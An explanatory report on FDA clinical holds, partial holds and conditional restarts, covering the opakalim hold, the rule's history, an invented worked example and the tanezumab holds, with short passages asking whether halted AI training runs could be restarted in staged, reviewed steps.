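# Partial clinical holds and conditional restart of drug trials under FDA rules, and whether AI training could restart in the same way

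## What a clinical hold is and what a partial hold leaves running

A clinical hold is an order from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that delays a proposed drug trial or suspends one already under way. The FDA can halt all testing of an experimental drug in people, or only some of it, such as a single trial or doses above a certain level. It can also let a halted trial resume under limits and relax them later. Partial halts and gradual restarts could be a model for training large AI systems, which a developer or government might want to halt and then resume at a smaller scale.

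### The opakalim hold of September 2026

On September 4, 2026, FDA imposed a partial hold on opakalim, an epilepsy drug that Biohaven was testing in late-stage trials. Rodent studies had drawn attention to one of the drug's metabolites, which are substances the body produces as it breaks a drug down. According to Biohaven's *Form 8-K* (2026), a disclosure to investors, there was too little information to judge the metabolite's risk to people. FDA therefore barred the company from enrolling new patients until it had more data from laboratory and animal studies. More than 600 patients had already entered the trials, which randomly assign people to the drug or a placebo, and their dosing continued.

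The order stopped recruitment for RISE 2, one of Biohaven's two main trials of opakalim. The other, RISE 3, had enrolled its last patient in June and continued towards results in the second half of 2026. Both trials measure how far the drug changes the average number of seizures in 28 days, in adults whose focal epilepsy (seizures that start in one part of the brain) has resisted other drugs. Alvarado (2026), in *FDA places partial hold on Biohaven’s epilepsy drug*, reported that the hold did not affect RISE 3, while Lee (2026), in *SK biopharmaceuticals says $400 mil. opakalim payment awaits FDA hold resolution*, reported that FDA had placed both trials under it. Both accounts can be true, because a ban on new enrollment has no effect on a trial that has finished enrolling.

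SK Biopharmaceuticals, a Korean company that had agreed in August to license opakalim for $400 million upfront, told reporters that the metabolite finding was a toxicity in rats and that no patient had suffered a newly detected side effect. According to Lee, SK had known of the finding before it signed. Its own researchers and outside experts, including former FDA reviewers, had concluded that the toxicity probably came from a quirk of rodent metabolism. SK had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Biohaven called the significance for humans uncertain. FDA's demand for data fits Biohaven's view, since the agency had not found that opakalim harms people, only that nobody could yet rule it out.

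Although this order was mild, Biohaven's shares fell by more than 10% on the day after the filing. Alvarado noted that some analysts thought approval would depend on RISE 2, the trial that had stopped recruiting.

### How a trial is set up and who can stop it

A trial's sponsor is the company, institution or person responsible for it. Biohaven was the sponsor for opakalim. Before a sponsor gives an unapproved drug to people in the United States, it files an investigational new drug application (IND) with FDA. The IND describes the drug, the animal data and the protocol, which is the written plan of the trial. One IND can cover several trials. FDA reviews a new application before the first trial starts, so it can place a hold on a trial that has not yet treated anyone.

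Testing in people normally moves through three phases. Phase 1 mainly tests safety, typically in 20 to 80 people. In phase 2, researchers look for signs of benefit and a suitable dose in patients with the disease, usually no more than a few hundred. Phase 3 enrolls several hundred to several thousand people and provides most of the evidence FDA uses to decide whether to approve the drug. Sponsors sometimes merge phases, as Biohaven did with its phase 2/3 epilepsy trials.

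Phase 1 investigators often raise the dose in steps, a practice known as dose escalation. A small group takes a low dose, the investigators watch for side effects, and the next group takes more only if the first group's results allow it. The waiting matters as much as the size of the dose, because if everyone is dosed at once and one person reacts badly, it is too late to spare the others. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists dosing all subjects at the same time as an example of a reason for a hold when the product has a high potential for an unpredictable acute reaction.

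Drug trials expose more people, and often use higher doses, as evidence accumulates. A partial hold can stop these increases or return a program to a lower level of exposure.

Besides FDA, an ethics review board, which US rules call an institutional review board, also oversees a trial. It must approve the protocol and the consent form before the trial begins, and it can withdraw its approval later. Many larger trials also have a data monitoring committee, a group of experts independent of the sponsor who examine the results as they come in. In a blinded trial, neither patients nor their doctors know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo, but the committee can see the results by group. If deaths or injuries are more common in one group, the committee can advise the sponsor to change or stop the trial, though this advice is not binding as an FDA order is.

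### Full and partial holds

A full hold covers all trials under the IND. If a trial has not begun, nobody may receive the drug. If it is under way, the sponsor may not give the drug to new subjects. FDA also expects patients already in the trial to stop taking the drug, unless the agency specifically permits them to continue for their safety.

A partial hold covers only some of the work under the IND. FDA might stop one trial and let another continue, or bar new enrollment in all of them, as it did with opakalim. It might instead set a dose cap, the highest dose allowed during the partial hold. It can also require a review step, where FDA must see data before the sponsor may raise the dose further.

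These variants let different parts of a trial continue, and the word "partial" alone does not show which. A trial under a dose cap may still recruit, while one under an enrollment ban may still give its highest dose to everyone already enrolled. *Responding to a Clinical Hold*, a guide for drug developers from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), therefore tells a sponsor to find out at once whether its hold is full or partial, and whether enrolled patients can continue without interruption.

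### Why enrolled patients may continue when new ones may not

The opakalim order treats new patients differently from the 600 already in the trials, and the justification is that the two groups face different choices. The metabolite might be dangerous to both, and the 600 had been exposed to it for longer. But someone outside the trials can avoid the risk by not enrolling, and gives up only a chance of benefit, while a patient already taking the drug has to weigh the risk of continuing against the risk of stopping.

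Stopping treatment can do harm in two ways. First, the patient may lose a benefit. According to NIH, FDA may allow treatment to continue where the potential benefits outweigh the risks. There was some evidence that opakalim helped patients. Biohaven (2026) announced in June that in its open-label extension study, 54% of participants on 75 mg a day had at least halved their seizure frequency compared with the period before they entered the original trial. This is weak evidence that the drug works, because an open-label study has no placebo group, everyone in it knows what they are taking, and people whom a drug does not help tend to drop out. But it suggests that many participants were doing better than before, and taking the drug away would have risked reversing that improvement.

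The other harm comes from withdrawal itself. Stopping an epilepsy drug abruptly can make seizures more frequent or bring on a prolonged one, a risk that people who never started the drug don't face. This is why the labels of approved epilepsy drugs commonly advise doctors to reduce the dose gradually.

NIH warns that interrupting dosing also disrupts data collection. The RISE trials compare opakalim with placebo over periods of 8 and 12 weeks, so a gap of even a few weeks would have damaged the comparison, and participants would have taken their risks for a less useful answer.

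Continuing treatment is still risky. If the metabolite does its damage slowly, each further week of treatment does more harm, all of it to patients already enrolled. The case for letting them continue is strong when the hazard is uncertain and the drug seems to be helping, but much weaker when patients have already died of a sudden reaction. For opakalim, the balance favored continuing because more than 1,200 people had taken the drug and, Lee reports, SK's review of the clinical data had found no adverse event that it could tie directly to the toxicity in rats. This is somewhat reassuring, but SK has an interest in the outcome, and its review could have missed a slow or rare injury.

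### From the hold letter to a restart

FDA normally tries to settle a problem with the sponsor before it issues a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious danger. FDA can give the order by telephone. It then sends a hold letter stating which studies the hold covers, why FDA imposed it and what the sponsor must do.

The sponsor answers with a complete response, a submission that addresses every deficiency in the letter. FDA has 30 days from receipt to review it. The trial stays on hold until FDA tells the sponsor that it may proceed, even if the sponsor believes it has solved the problem.

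The contents of the response depend on the problem. Biohaven needed animal and laboratory data. Another sponsor might have to change how it makes the drug or formally amend the protocol, the trial's written plan. An amendment can lower the dose, exclude patients at special risk or add blood tests. A sponsor can usually put an amendment into effect once it has submitted the change to FDA and the review board has approved it, but under a hold it must also wait for FDA to clear the restart. Conditions for a restart fit naturally in an amendment because the investigators who treat the patients work from the protocol.

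The press often confuses a sponsor's complete response with a complete response letter. A sponsor writes a complete response to get a trial moving again. A complete response letter comes from FDA after the sponsor has finished its trials and applied to market the drug, and it declines to approve the drug for sale. Biohaven has dealt with both procedures. Biohaven (2025) announced that FDA had sent it a complete response letter for troriluzole, a drug for an inherited disease of movement and balance. FDA objected to the evidence that the drug worked, including possible bias in a study that compared treated patients with untreated people from outside the trial. The letter did not put a trial on hold. After such a letter, a sponsor that still wants approval makes a new submission. Alvarado (2026), in *Biohaven’s previously rejected rare disease drug to get fresh FDA review*, reported that FDA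 accepted one for troriluzole in October 2026.

The 30-day clock does not limit how long a hold lasts, because it starts only when the response is complete, and FDA may find the response inadequate. Lee reports that in September Biohaven expected to submit its data in late September or early October and to see the matter resolved in October or November. SK and Biohaven were discussing closing their licensing deal after that. 현 (2026), in *SK바이오팜, 오파칼림 도입 막바지···"FDA 임상 보류와 별개*, reported that the companies decided to close without waiting for FDA because lifting the hold was taking longer than they had expected. They closed on December 3, with the hold still in force after 90 days. SK paid $350 million at once and agreed to share the extra costs of the hold, according to 전 (2026), in *SK바이오팜, 뇌전증 신약 '오파칼림' 기술도입 완료*, while Biohaven kept responsibility for the trials in progress.

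### Voluntary pauses and ordered holds

Biohaven also stopped enrolling patients at its sites outside the United States, a step it described as voluntary. The two pauses would have looked the same to a patient hoping to join RISE 2, since neither an American nor a European clinic could enroll them.

A clinical hold and a sponsor's voluntary pause differ in who can end them. A sponsor that pauses voluntarily sets its own conditions for restarting and can revise them. It may still need a review board's agreement, and a sensible sponsor will consult its regulators, but it doesn't need FDA to lift an order. Under a clinical hold, FDA decides what evidence is enough. FDA also lists the deficiencies in writing and can check the sponsor's answer against that list, whereas a sponsor that pauses voluntarily may never have to state its reasons so exactly.

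In practice, the line between a voluntary pause and a hold can blur. FDA usually raises a problem before it issues an order, so a sponsor may pause "voluntarily" knowing that a hold is likely to follow. Such a pause protects patients just as well as a hold while it lasts, but it is less dependable when the sponsor is short of money or a competitor is close behind, because the sponsor decides when to resume.

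### The parallel with AI training

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model from data, and its size is usually measured by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. During a run, developers save checkpoints, copies of the partly trained model that they can test or train further, so a stopped run does not have to start again from nothing. They also carry out capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as breaking into computer systems. One can outline a staged restart of a halted run, in which each step is larger than the last and allowed only after review. A limit on compute would replace the dose cap, and the evaluation of a checkpoint would replace the safety data from a group of patients. It is much less clear whether this would work. Regulators can usually learn something about a higher dose from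 a low one while putting fewer people at risk. A staged restart would need a smaller amount of training to be similarly informative about a larger amount, and to carry less risk. It would also need someone other than the developer to have the authority to refuse the next step.

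## 1987 to 2023: the hold rule, the 30-day deadline and the procedure today

US law forbids a company to ship a drug across state lines until FDA has approved it for sale. *SOPP 8201* (2026), the working procedure of FDA's biologics center, explains that an IND asks for an exemption from that ban so that the sponsor can test the drug in people first. FDA can stop a trial because it can suspend the exemption it granted. FDA was already placing trials on hold by the 1980s, but its regulations did not yet set out how.

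### The 1987 rule

In March 1987 FDA rewrote its IND regulations and gave the clinical hold its own section, 21 CFR 312.42. Several commenters on the draft wanted more protection for sponsors. One asked for 48 hours' notice before a safety hold and longer notice before any other kind. Another accepted immediate holds where patients' safety or rights were at stake, but wanted every other hold to wait until the sponsor had exhausted its appeals, including a formal hearing.

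FDA refused both requests. In the preamble to the rule, *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the agency pointed out that its reviewers have little time. A new trial can start 30 days after the sponsor files, and a sponsor can make substantial changes to a running trial without waiting. If a hold took weeks to take effect, patients could be taking the drug in the meantime.

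The commenters did persuade FDA to limit the scope of a hold. One had objected that it would be unreasonable to halt a trial with six investigators because one of them was unqualified. FDA agreed that such a hold would ordinarily cover only that investigator's study, and it required the order to name the studies it covers. The change in timing was worse for sponsors. The draft had given FDA 15 days to explain a hold in writing, but the final rule allowed 30 because FDA doubted that it could write a full explanation in 15.

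The rule gave FDA 30 days to stop a new trial and 30 more to explain why, but set no deadline for deciding whether to lift the hold once the sponsor had responded. A sponsor that believed it had fixed the problem might wait months without a written explanation of what was still wrong, while its clinics sat idle and its patients went without the drug.

### The 30-day deadline

Congress dealt with this gap in section 117 of the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act, which President Clinton signed on November 21, 1997. When a sponsor asks FDA in writing to remove a hold, the agency must give a written decision, with reasons, within 30 days. The act also confirmed FDA's authority to impose holds.

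FDA made a similar commitment under its user-fee program, in which drug companies help pay for the agency's reviews. According to FDA's *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (2000), the agency promised to answer at least 75% of complete responses within 30 days in fiscal year 1998, and set a goal of 90% for 1999 to 2002.

FDA first gave sponsors instructions in April 1998, in *Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses to Clinical Holds* (1998). Much of this guidance covers how to label and mail a response, including the large, bold heading it should carry, because FDA could not track a deadline without knowing which submission had started it. A revised version replaced the guidance in October 2000. *Revised Guidance for Industry on Submitting and Reviewing Complete Responses* (2000), the notice announcing the revision, says that FDA owes the 30-day reply to every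 sponsor, while the user-fee goals apply only to commercial INDs. A university doctor running a small trial therefore has the same right to an answer as a drug company, though FDA does not count that doctor's case when it measures its performance against the goals.

Between the two guidances, FDA wrote the deadline into section 312.42. The statute starts the 30 days when FDA receives a written request. Under FDA's *Investigational New Drug Applications; Clinical Holds* (1998), the 30 days start only when the request comes with a complete response to the issues in the hold order. FDA had some basis for this reading, because the law also requires the request to contain enough information to support removing the hold, as FDA's *Supporting Statement* for the guidance notes. Even so, FDA decides whether a response is complete, and therefore when its own deadline begins.

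Since the 1998 rule, ending any hold has also required FDA's permission. Under the old text, the terms of certain holds could let a trial resume without word from FDA once the sponsor had made the required correction. FDA deleted the sentence allowing this, reasoning that a problem the sponsor can fix without supervision does not need a hold.

Section 312.42 has changed little in this century. FDA's *Clinical hold for products intended for life threatening conditions* (2000) amended the grounds for a hold, and another amendment followed in 2009. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) has the same wording as the rule now in force.

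Most of the later changes have been to FDA's internal procedures. Its drug center, which handles most medicines, follows *IND Clinical Holds* (2018). Its biologics center, which handles vaccines, gene therapies, blood products and other products, follows SOPP 8201, which it revised twice in 2023. Under the September revision, if a sponsor stops a trial itself for safety reasons and tells FDA that it is investigating, the center may place the trial on hold without first trying to settle the matter, and the sponsor can then no longer restart when it chooses.

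### Grounds for a hold

The eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations, gives five grounds for holding a phase 1 trial:

- The trial exposes people, or would expose them, to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The investigators lack the training and experience to run it.
- The investigator brochure, which tells the trial's doctors what the sponsor knows about the drug, is misleading, erroneous or materially incomplete.
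- The IND does not contain enough of the required information for FDA to assess the risks.
- The drug is for a life-threatening disease that affects both sexes, and the trial shuts out men or women who could have children because the drug might harm their fertility or their offspring. There are exceptions, for instance for a study that concerns only one sex.

All five grounds also apply to phase 2 and phase 3 trials. A sixth, which applies only to these later phases, lets FDA hold a trial whose plan is "clearly deficient in design to meet its stated objectives." In 1987, one commenter wanted this ground for phase 1 too, while several others wanted it removed, arguing that FDA should not stop a trial over its scientific quality. FDA kept it for the later phases because people should not take risks in a trial that cannot answer its question. It left phase 1 design to sponsors so as not to obstruct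 early research, and accepted that a few poor studies would get through. FDA chose the word "clearly" deliberately, and it puts a substantial burden on the agency to show that the flaw is critical.

Insufficient information is the broadest ground for a hold, because FDA can use it without showing that a drug is harmful, or even that it probably is. The opakalim order looks like a hold of this kind, since Biohaven described the problem as a lack of information about the metabolite's risk to people. A sponsor can answer such a hold by supplying the missing data. If FDA has found an unreasonable risk, more data may help, but the sponsor will often have to change the trial.

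Faulty manufacturing is not a listed reason for a clinical hold, although it is one for terminating an IND. FDA explained in 1987 that a manufacturing defect can still justify a hold if it creates an unreasonable and significant risk to patients.

FDA has separate grounds for holding studies without a rigorous design, such as those with no proper comparison group. It can hold such a study if the study is drawing patients away from a better trial, or if there is not enough of the drug for both. In those cases FDA ordinarily intends to stop only new enrollment and let people already taking the drug continue. This is the closest section 312.42 comes to describing an enrollment-only hold, and it concerns competition between studies. For a safety hold, the rule provides only that FDA may permit enrolled patients to continue in the interest of their safety.

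### An invented hold, day by day

Suppose a company called Halden is running a phase 2 trial of a pill for a skin disease, with patients on 50, 100 or 200 mg a day. It is the only trial under the IND, and the drug center oversees it.

On March 2, 2026, Halden concludes that the pill may have caused serious liver injury in two patients on 200 mg, a reaction that its investigator brochure does not mention. Halden has 15 calendar days to notify FDA and its investigators. If either case had been fatal or life-threatening, Halden would have had to notify FDA within 7 days of learning of it. Halden reports the cases on March 9.

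Two days later, FDA reviewers call the company to discuss their concern. At the drug center, a team leader or more senior manager must take part. Halden offers to test patients' livers monthly instead of every three months. The reviewers reply that both patients fell ill within three weeks of a normal test. FDA said in 2000 that discussion could settle most potential holds, particularly those about inadequate monitoring, but this call does not settle the reviewers' concern.

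On March 17 the director of the FDA division responsible for the drug decides on a full hold and joins the phone call to inform Halden. FDA could also have used secure email. The order identifies the trial, briefly gives the reason and takes effect immediately. Halden stops recruiting and takes its patients off the pill.

FDA now has until April 16 to send the hold letter, and sends it on April 10. The letter lists three deficiencies. Halden has not compared liver results across the three doses, it has not fully investigated the two injuries, and its protocol has neither adequate liver testing nor a rule for when to stop. Under a separate heading at the end, FDA suggests a better questionnaire for measuring itching. Because this is a "nonhold" issue, Halden should answer it in a separate submission, so that its response to the hold covers only the deficiencies.

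On May 12, Halden sends what it calls a complete response, containing a revised protocol and a report on the two injuries. Halden promises to send the comparison of doses later. The drug center allows 14 days to check whether a response is complete. On May 21 it tells Halden that this one is not, and that the 30-day clock has not started. The biologics center allows itself up to 30 days to give the same notice, so if Halden had been testing a vaccine or a gene therapy, it might not have heard until June 11.

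The missing comparison arrives on June 9, which completes the response, so FDA must reply by July 9. If Halden sends further material before then, the division can review it in the time that remains or start a new 30-day count from the day it arrived, which could delay the reply by up to a month.

On July 7 FDA lifts the full hold and imposes a partial one. Halden may resume the trial at 50 and 100 mg. Nobody may take 200 mg until FDA has reviewed 12 weeks of liver results from 40 patients.

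| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days | Who had to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the order to the hold letter | March 17 to April 10 | 24 | FDA |
| Preparing the first response | April 10 to May 12 | 32 | Halden |
| Checking whether it was complete | May 12 to May 21 | 9 | FDA |
| Adding the missing analysis | May 21 to June 9 | 19 | Halden |
| Reviewing the complete response | June 9 to July 7 | 28 | FDA |

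The full hold lasted 112 days, but Congress's deadline covered only the last 28. Halden was lucky that the slowest thing FDA asked for was an analysis of existing data. A new animal study could have added months, none of which would have counted toward FDA's 30-day deadline.

Using data from 2004 and 2005, FDA estimated that a sponsor spends about 284 hours preparing and submitting one complete response. At the agency's assumed average wage of $50 an hour, this comes to $14,200.

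A missed deadline has no automatic consequence, and the trial stays stopped while the review continues. If reviewers see that they will need more than 30 days, they telephone the sponsor to discuss their progress and explain what they are doing to finish.

For a trial that has not begun, FDA must decide on a hold within 30 days of receiving the IND. Since December 2023, the biologics center has aimed to ask for missing information by day 21, staff and workload permitting, which leaves the sponsor a few days to answer. The review team gives the division director its recommendation at least two business days before the deadline. If day 30 falls on a weekend, the center contacts the sponsor on the Friday before.

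FDA has been trying to loosen this timetable. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation Trialblazer* (2026), a law firm's account of the agency's plans, describes a pilot in which FDA would review finished parts of an IND before receiving the whole application. The 30-day clock would still start only when the last part arrived, but reviewers would have more time to find problems and sponsors more time to fix them, which FDA expects to make holds less likely. FDA has since launched an Expedited IND Pilot Program and took requests to join until October 30, 2026.

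### Three possible answers to a complete response

After reviewing a complete response, FDA can continue the hold, replace a full hold with a partial one, or lift the hold entirely. It must give its reasons in writing. It may continue a hold because the sponsor has not resolved an old deficiency or because the response has revealed a new one. The biologics center can also combine these decisions in a single letter, for example by releasing one trial under an IND and keeping another on hold.

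FDA tells its drug-center staff that a response is complete when the sponsor has addressed every deficiency in the hold letter, even if the answers do not resolve them. Suppose the letter to Halden had asked why a dose of 200 mg was safe when dogs had suffered liver damage at a comparable exposure. Halden might answer that dogs break the drug down differently, and cite two published papers. That would address the question, and if the rest of the response were complete, the 30-day clock would start. FDA might then find the papers unconvincing and continue the hold. If Halden had skipped the question, FDA would only have to notify it that the response was incomplete.

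The distinction protects sponsors, at least on paper. If a response were complete only once it had satisfied the reviewers, the clock would start only after FDA had decided, and the deadline would have no effect. Under the current rule, a sponsor with a disputed argument can get a decision with reasons within 30 days, and can appeal it. But reviewers must still judge whether an answer is weak or missing. If Halden argued that a study FDA had requested was unnecessary, reviewers could treat this either as an answer or as a failure to answer. The second view is easier to justify under the biologics center's definition, which requires a complete response to be adequate for a decision on the hold.

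### What FDA's silence permits

If a sponsor files a new IND and hears nothing from FDA, the IND goes into effect 30 days after FDA receives it. The sponsor may then begin the trial without FDA's explicit approval, provided the review board has approved it. Emergency research on patients who cannot consent, such as people brought in unconscious, is a rare exception and needs FDA's written authorization beforehand.

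FDA's silence has no such effect on a held trial. Under section 312.42, the sponsor may not proceed until FDA has notified it that the hold is over, even if the 30-day response time has passed. If FDA had not replied by July 9, Halden would have been justified in complaining but still could not have dosed anyone.

If a running trial is not on hold, the sponsor can raise the dose or enroll many more patients without waiting for FDA. It amends the protocol with the review board's approval, and FDA can object afterwards by imposing a hold.

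A slow review of a new IND can therefore put patients at risk in a trial that FDA would have stopped, while slow review of a held trial delays the sponsor and keeps the drug from patients who might benefit. The stricter treatment of held trials makes sense because FDA has already found a specific problem with them, whereas most new applications have nothing seriously wrong. Anyone designing a staged restart for AI training would have to decide, at every step, whether training proceeds or waits when a reviewer misses a deadline. If it proceeds, a developer could get the next increase in compute by submitting more than the reviewer could read in time.

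### The kinds of condition

Section 312.42 does not list the conditions that FDA may attach to a restart. The guidances refer to "specific restrictions" and to allowing part of a protocol to proceed, so the agency can fit the restriction to the problem. In practice the conditions fall into a few types, and several can apply to one trial.

| Condition | What it does | How it might apply to Halden |
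|---|---|---|
| Dose cap | Sets the highest dose allowed while the partial hold lasts | Nobody takes more than 100 mg a day |
| Starting dose | Sets the dose at which treatment begins, before any increase | Every patient begins on 25 mg |
| Enrollment limit | Bars new patients or limits their number | No more than 40 people enter before FDA has seen results |
| Patient group | Admits only people with less to fear from the drug or more to gain | Nobody with a history of liver disease may join |
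| Monitoring | Adds tests or visits | Patients have a liver test every week for 12 weeks |
| Stopping rule | Fixes in advance the result that will end dosing, for one patient or for all | All dosing stops if two more patients suffer serious liver injury |
| Review step | Makes the next increase wait for FDA to see data and agree | FDA reviews results from 40 patients before anyone takes 200 mg |

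Each condition depends on an assumption about the harm. A dose cap helps if lower doses are safer, but does little against an allergic reaction that a small amount can set off. Extra monitoring helps when the injury has early signs and doctors can still reverse it. An enrollment limit reduces how many people can be hurt even when nobody understands the cause, but it also slows the collection of data that might explain the problem.

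In 1998, FDA distinguished partial holds from mere requests for data by whether the sponsor has to wait. A trial is under a partial hold if the next study cannot start until the agency has reviewed further data and specifically permitted the study. FDA can ask for the same data without imposing a hold, in which case the sponsor may start the next study without waiting. The difference has legal force because FDA's comments to a sponsor are purely advisory unless a hold order accompanies them.

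FDA can also impose a partial hold before any trial has been stopped. Its drug center may allow the trials a sponsor has proposed so far and bar later ones until the sponsor meets the agency's requirements. For example, a sponsor could run a short study at once but not begin a longer one until it has supplied results from a longer animal study.

### How the conditions bind

A hold can only prohibit actions, so FDA can use one to stop Halden from giving anyone 200 mg but not to make a doctor draw blood every week. To get the additional tests done, FDA keeps the hold in place until the sponsor writes them into the protocol, which the trial's doctors must follow.

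After the July 7 letter, Halden amends its protocol again. The May version already included more frequent liver tests and a stopping rule but kept a 200 mg group, which the new version suspends. Halden submits the amendment to FDA, gets the review board's approval and resumes dosing at 50 and 100 mg. The partial hold still bars the 200 mg dose, and neither an amendment nor the review board's approval can change that.

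Once the weekly safety tests are in the protocol, Halden needs another amendment to drop them, so it cannot quietly stop testing when the tests become expensive. If it runs the trial in a way that differs substantially from the protocol, FDA may propose to terminate the IND.

Suppose the results from the 40 patients are ready in January 2027 and look reassuring. A partial hold is still a clinical hold, so Halden follows the same procedure as before. It submits a complete response on January 12, and FDA has until February 11 to decide. The cap stays in place until Halden hears from the agency, which may allow the 200 mg dose, keep the cap, or allow 150 mg and ask for more data.

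If Halden had proposed the limit itself, by cutting the top dose to 100 mg in the protocol it sent in May, FDA could have accepted the plan and lifted the hold entirely. The guidances of 1998 and 2000 describe a partial hold as permission to proceed with restrictions "not proposed by the applicant." Patients would have taken the same doses either way. But under the partial hold, Halden needs FDA's permission to go back to 200 mg. With no hold in force, it could do so by submitting an amendment and getting the review board's approval, and FDA would have to act quickly to prevent it.

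Sponsors therefore have good reason to offer restrictions before FDA imposes them. A reviewer who fears that a sponsor will raise the dose too soon has equally good reason to insist on a partial hold. The drug center may have some freedom here, since its 2018 procedure uses the phrase "specific restrictions" without specifying who must have proposed them.

### Who decides and who can appeal

The director of the responsible review division makes the final decision to impose, change or lift a hold. At the drug center, directors may not delegate this authority. A team leader who disagrees with a reviewer records the disagreement in a separate document, and the director receives both recommendations. The biologics center follows much the same procedure, and in January 2026 it removed the step of notifying senior leadership of holds.

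This keeps the decision with someone who knows the drug and can act within days. It also means the official who imposed the hold judges whether the sponsor has answered it. A sponsor that disagrees can appeal, but FDA's *Formal Dispute Resolution* (2017) requires the sponsor to ask the division to reconsider first. If the division refuses, the sponsor can appeal to the next level of management, and then up through the center. FDA aims to respond within 30 days at each level, though the response may be a request for clarification or a meeting. After the last level in the center, the sponsor can ask the Commissioner, the head of FDA, to review the case, but the Commissioner may decline.

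A sponsor can also ask for an advisory committee of outside scientists to consider the dispute. FDA may refuse, and it does not have to follow the committee's advice.

An appeal can use only the information the division had when it decided. Even a new analysis of old data counts as new information, which the sponsor must send to the division instead. An appeal therefore suits a sponsor that thinks FDA misjudged the evidence. A sponsor with better evidence should submit it in a complete response, which also gets an answer within 30 days. The hold stays in force during an appeal, since FDA rejected the 1987 proposal to delay some holds until appeals were over.

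FDA generally accepts appeals under this procedure only from the sponsor, because it believes outsiders rarely have the information to support one. This generally excludes patients who want a trial to resume and doctors who think FDA let a dangerous trial restart too early.

### After a year on hold

If all the trials under an IND have been on hold for a year or more, FDA may place the IND on inactive status. In 1987 the agency described this as a way to "clear the books." FDA must first notify the sponsor, which has 30 days to argue that the IND should stay active. A continuing dispute over the hold can be a good enough reason to keep it active. Once the IND is inactive, the sponsor no longer files annual reports, and it must return or dispose of its stocks of the drug.

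A partial hold usually avoids this, because the one-year rule applies only when every trial under the IND is on hold. A partial hold has no time limit, so if Halden keeps treating patients at 100 mg, FDA can bar the 200 mg dose for years without the IND becoming inactive.

To revive an inactive IND, the sponsor submits an amendment with its plan for the coming year and the protocols it wants to use. It must then wait 30 days, unless FDA clears the work sooner or imposes a hold. The safer reading is that a trial already on hold also needs notice from FDA before it resumes, even if the 30 days pass without a response. Section 312.42 requires that notice, and nothing in the rule on inactive status cancels an existing hold.

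If an IND stays inactive for five years, FDA may move to terminate it, which would end all trials under it. Termination has the safeguards that commenters in 1987 wanted for holds. FDA must normally propose termination in writing, give the sponsor 30 days to respond, and offer a hearing if it rejects the response. It may terminate first and offer the hearing afterwards only if there is an immediate and substantial danger to people's health. After termination, the sponsor can still propose new studies under another IND.

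## 2010 to 2021: tanezumab trials restarted with lower doses and joint monitoring

Tanezumab, an experimental painkiller from Pfizer, spent years under partial holds. FDA stopped the drug's arthritis trials in June 2010 and, apart from a few months in 2012, did not let them proceed until 2015. By then Pfizer had halved the highest dose, restricted patients' use of other painkillers and arranged regular X-rays of their joints.

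Injured or inflamed tissue releases a protein called nerve growth factor, which makes pain-sensing nerves more sensitive. Tanezumab is an antibody that binds to this protein and keeps it from acting on the nerves. Pfizer developed the drug mainly for osteoarthritis, in which joints gradually lose cartilage and the bone around them changes. According to Pfizer's *Briefing Document* (2021), about 31 million American adults have symptoms of the disease. Many take nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs) such as naproxen, which can cause stomach bleeding and heart attacks, or opioids, which can cause addiction.

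### The joint damage of 2010

In April 2010 FDA learned of unusual joint damage in the osteoarthritis trials. Investigators first described it as osteonecrosis, the death of bone, and some patients needed joint replacements. Later reviews found that most cases were rapidly progressive osteoarthritis, in which a joint loses cartilage or bone far faster than usual. FDA (2021) noted in a briefing document for outside advisers that this condition had been so obscure that a search of the medical literature for its name found only one paper from before 2012.

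The damage was hard to interpret because osteoarthritis destroys joints anyway. Some of the best evidence came from Study 1025, a trial of about 2,700 patients that compared tanezumab, NSAIDs and combinations of the two. Patients on NSAIDs alone developed rapidly progressive osteoarthritis at a rate of 0.2 cases per 100 patient-years (one patient-year is one person followed for a year). The rate was 0.9 on 5 mg of tanezumab and 1.7 on 10 mg. Among patients who also took an NSAID, the rates were 2.1 and 3.1, respectively.

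Counting only joint replacements would have been misleading. Patients who took tanezumab alone had no more of them than patients who took NSAIDs, though patients who took both had clearly more. Investigators needed X-rays to see how tanezumab alone affected joints, and few patients in these early trials had repeat X-rays.

### Four partial holds

None of FDA's holds on tanezumab covered the whole IND. The June 2010 order applied only to osteoarthritis trials. Pfizer and parts of FDA's history of the program describe it as a partial hold, though elsewhere the history calls it just a "clinical hold."

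| Date of order | Reason | What FDA stopped | When it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 19, 2008 | Too little information on the drug's chemical stability | Part of the program | October 29, 2008 |
| June 23, 2010 | Joint damage | Phase 2 and 3 trials in osteoarthritis | August 2012 |
| December 23, 2010 | Joint damage | Trials in other chronic pain | August 2012 |
| December 14, 2012 | Nerve changes in animals | Phase 3 trials in osteoarthritis and low back pain | March 20, 2015 |

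FDA at first thought tanezumab endangered only arthritic joints, so it allowed trials for other kinds of pain to continue without osteoarthritis patients. On December 2, 2010, it cleared two of these trials, in diabetic nerve pain and a painful bladder condition. Three weeks later it stopped both and let only a study in terminal cancer patients continue. It asked Pfizer for rigorous data to support any other explanation of the joint damage.

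Two other companies were developing drugs that block nerve growth factor. After a pathologist confirmed bone death in a patient on one of their drugs, FDA eventually placed the whole class on hold. Pfizer had imposed its own worldwide pause.

The halt made it harder to learn the effects of long-term treatment. Pfizer had enrolled more than 2,100 people in an extension study that was meant to last two years, but only about 10% completed even the first year. The study had no untreated group, so it could not have settled the question, but the lack of long-term data counted against the drug in 2021.

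FDA imposed the last hold because animal studies of a drug in the class had found changes in the sympathetic nervous system, which helps control heart rate, blood pressure and sweating. The hold stopped an osteoarthritis trial that FDA had cleared less than four months earlier. FDA lifted the hold by mistake in July 2013 and took almost six weeks to tell Pfizer that it was still in force. Pfizer ran further animal studies and sent its complete response in February 2015, and FDA lifted the hold the next month. The later trials checked patients for signs of this nerve damage and found no increase, although FDA cautioned that the symptoms are too vague to rule it out.

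### The conditions of the restart

On March 12, 2012, an FDA advisory committee discussed whether development should continue. Its members accepted that tanezumab was linked to rapidly progressive osteoarthritis, but they saw a need for new kinds of painkiller. They supported further trials, with extensive joint imaging, in people whom existing drugs did not help enough.

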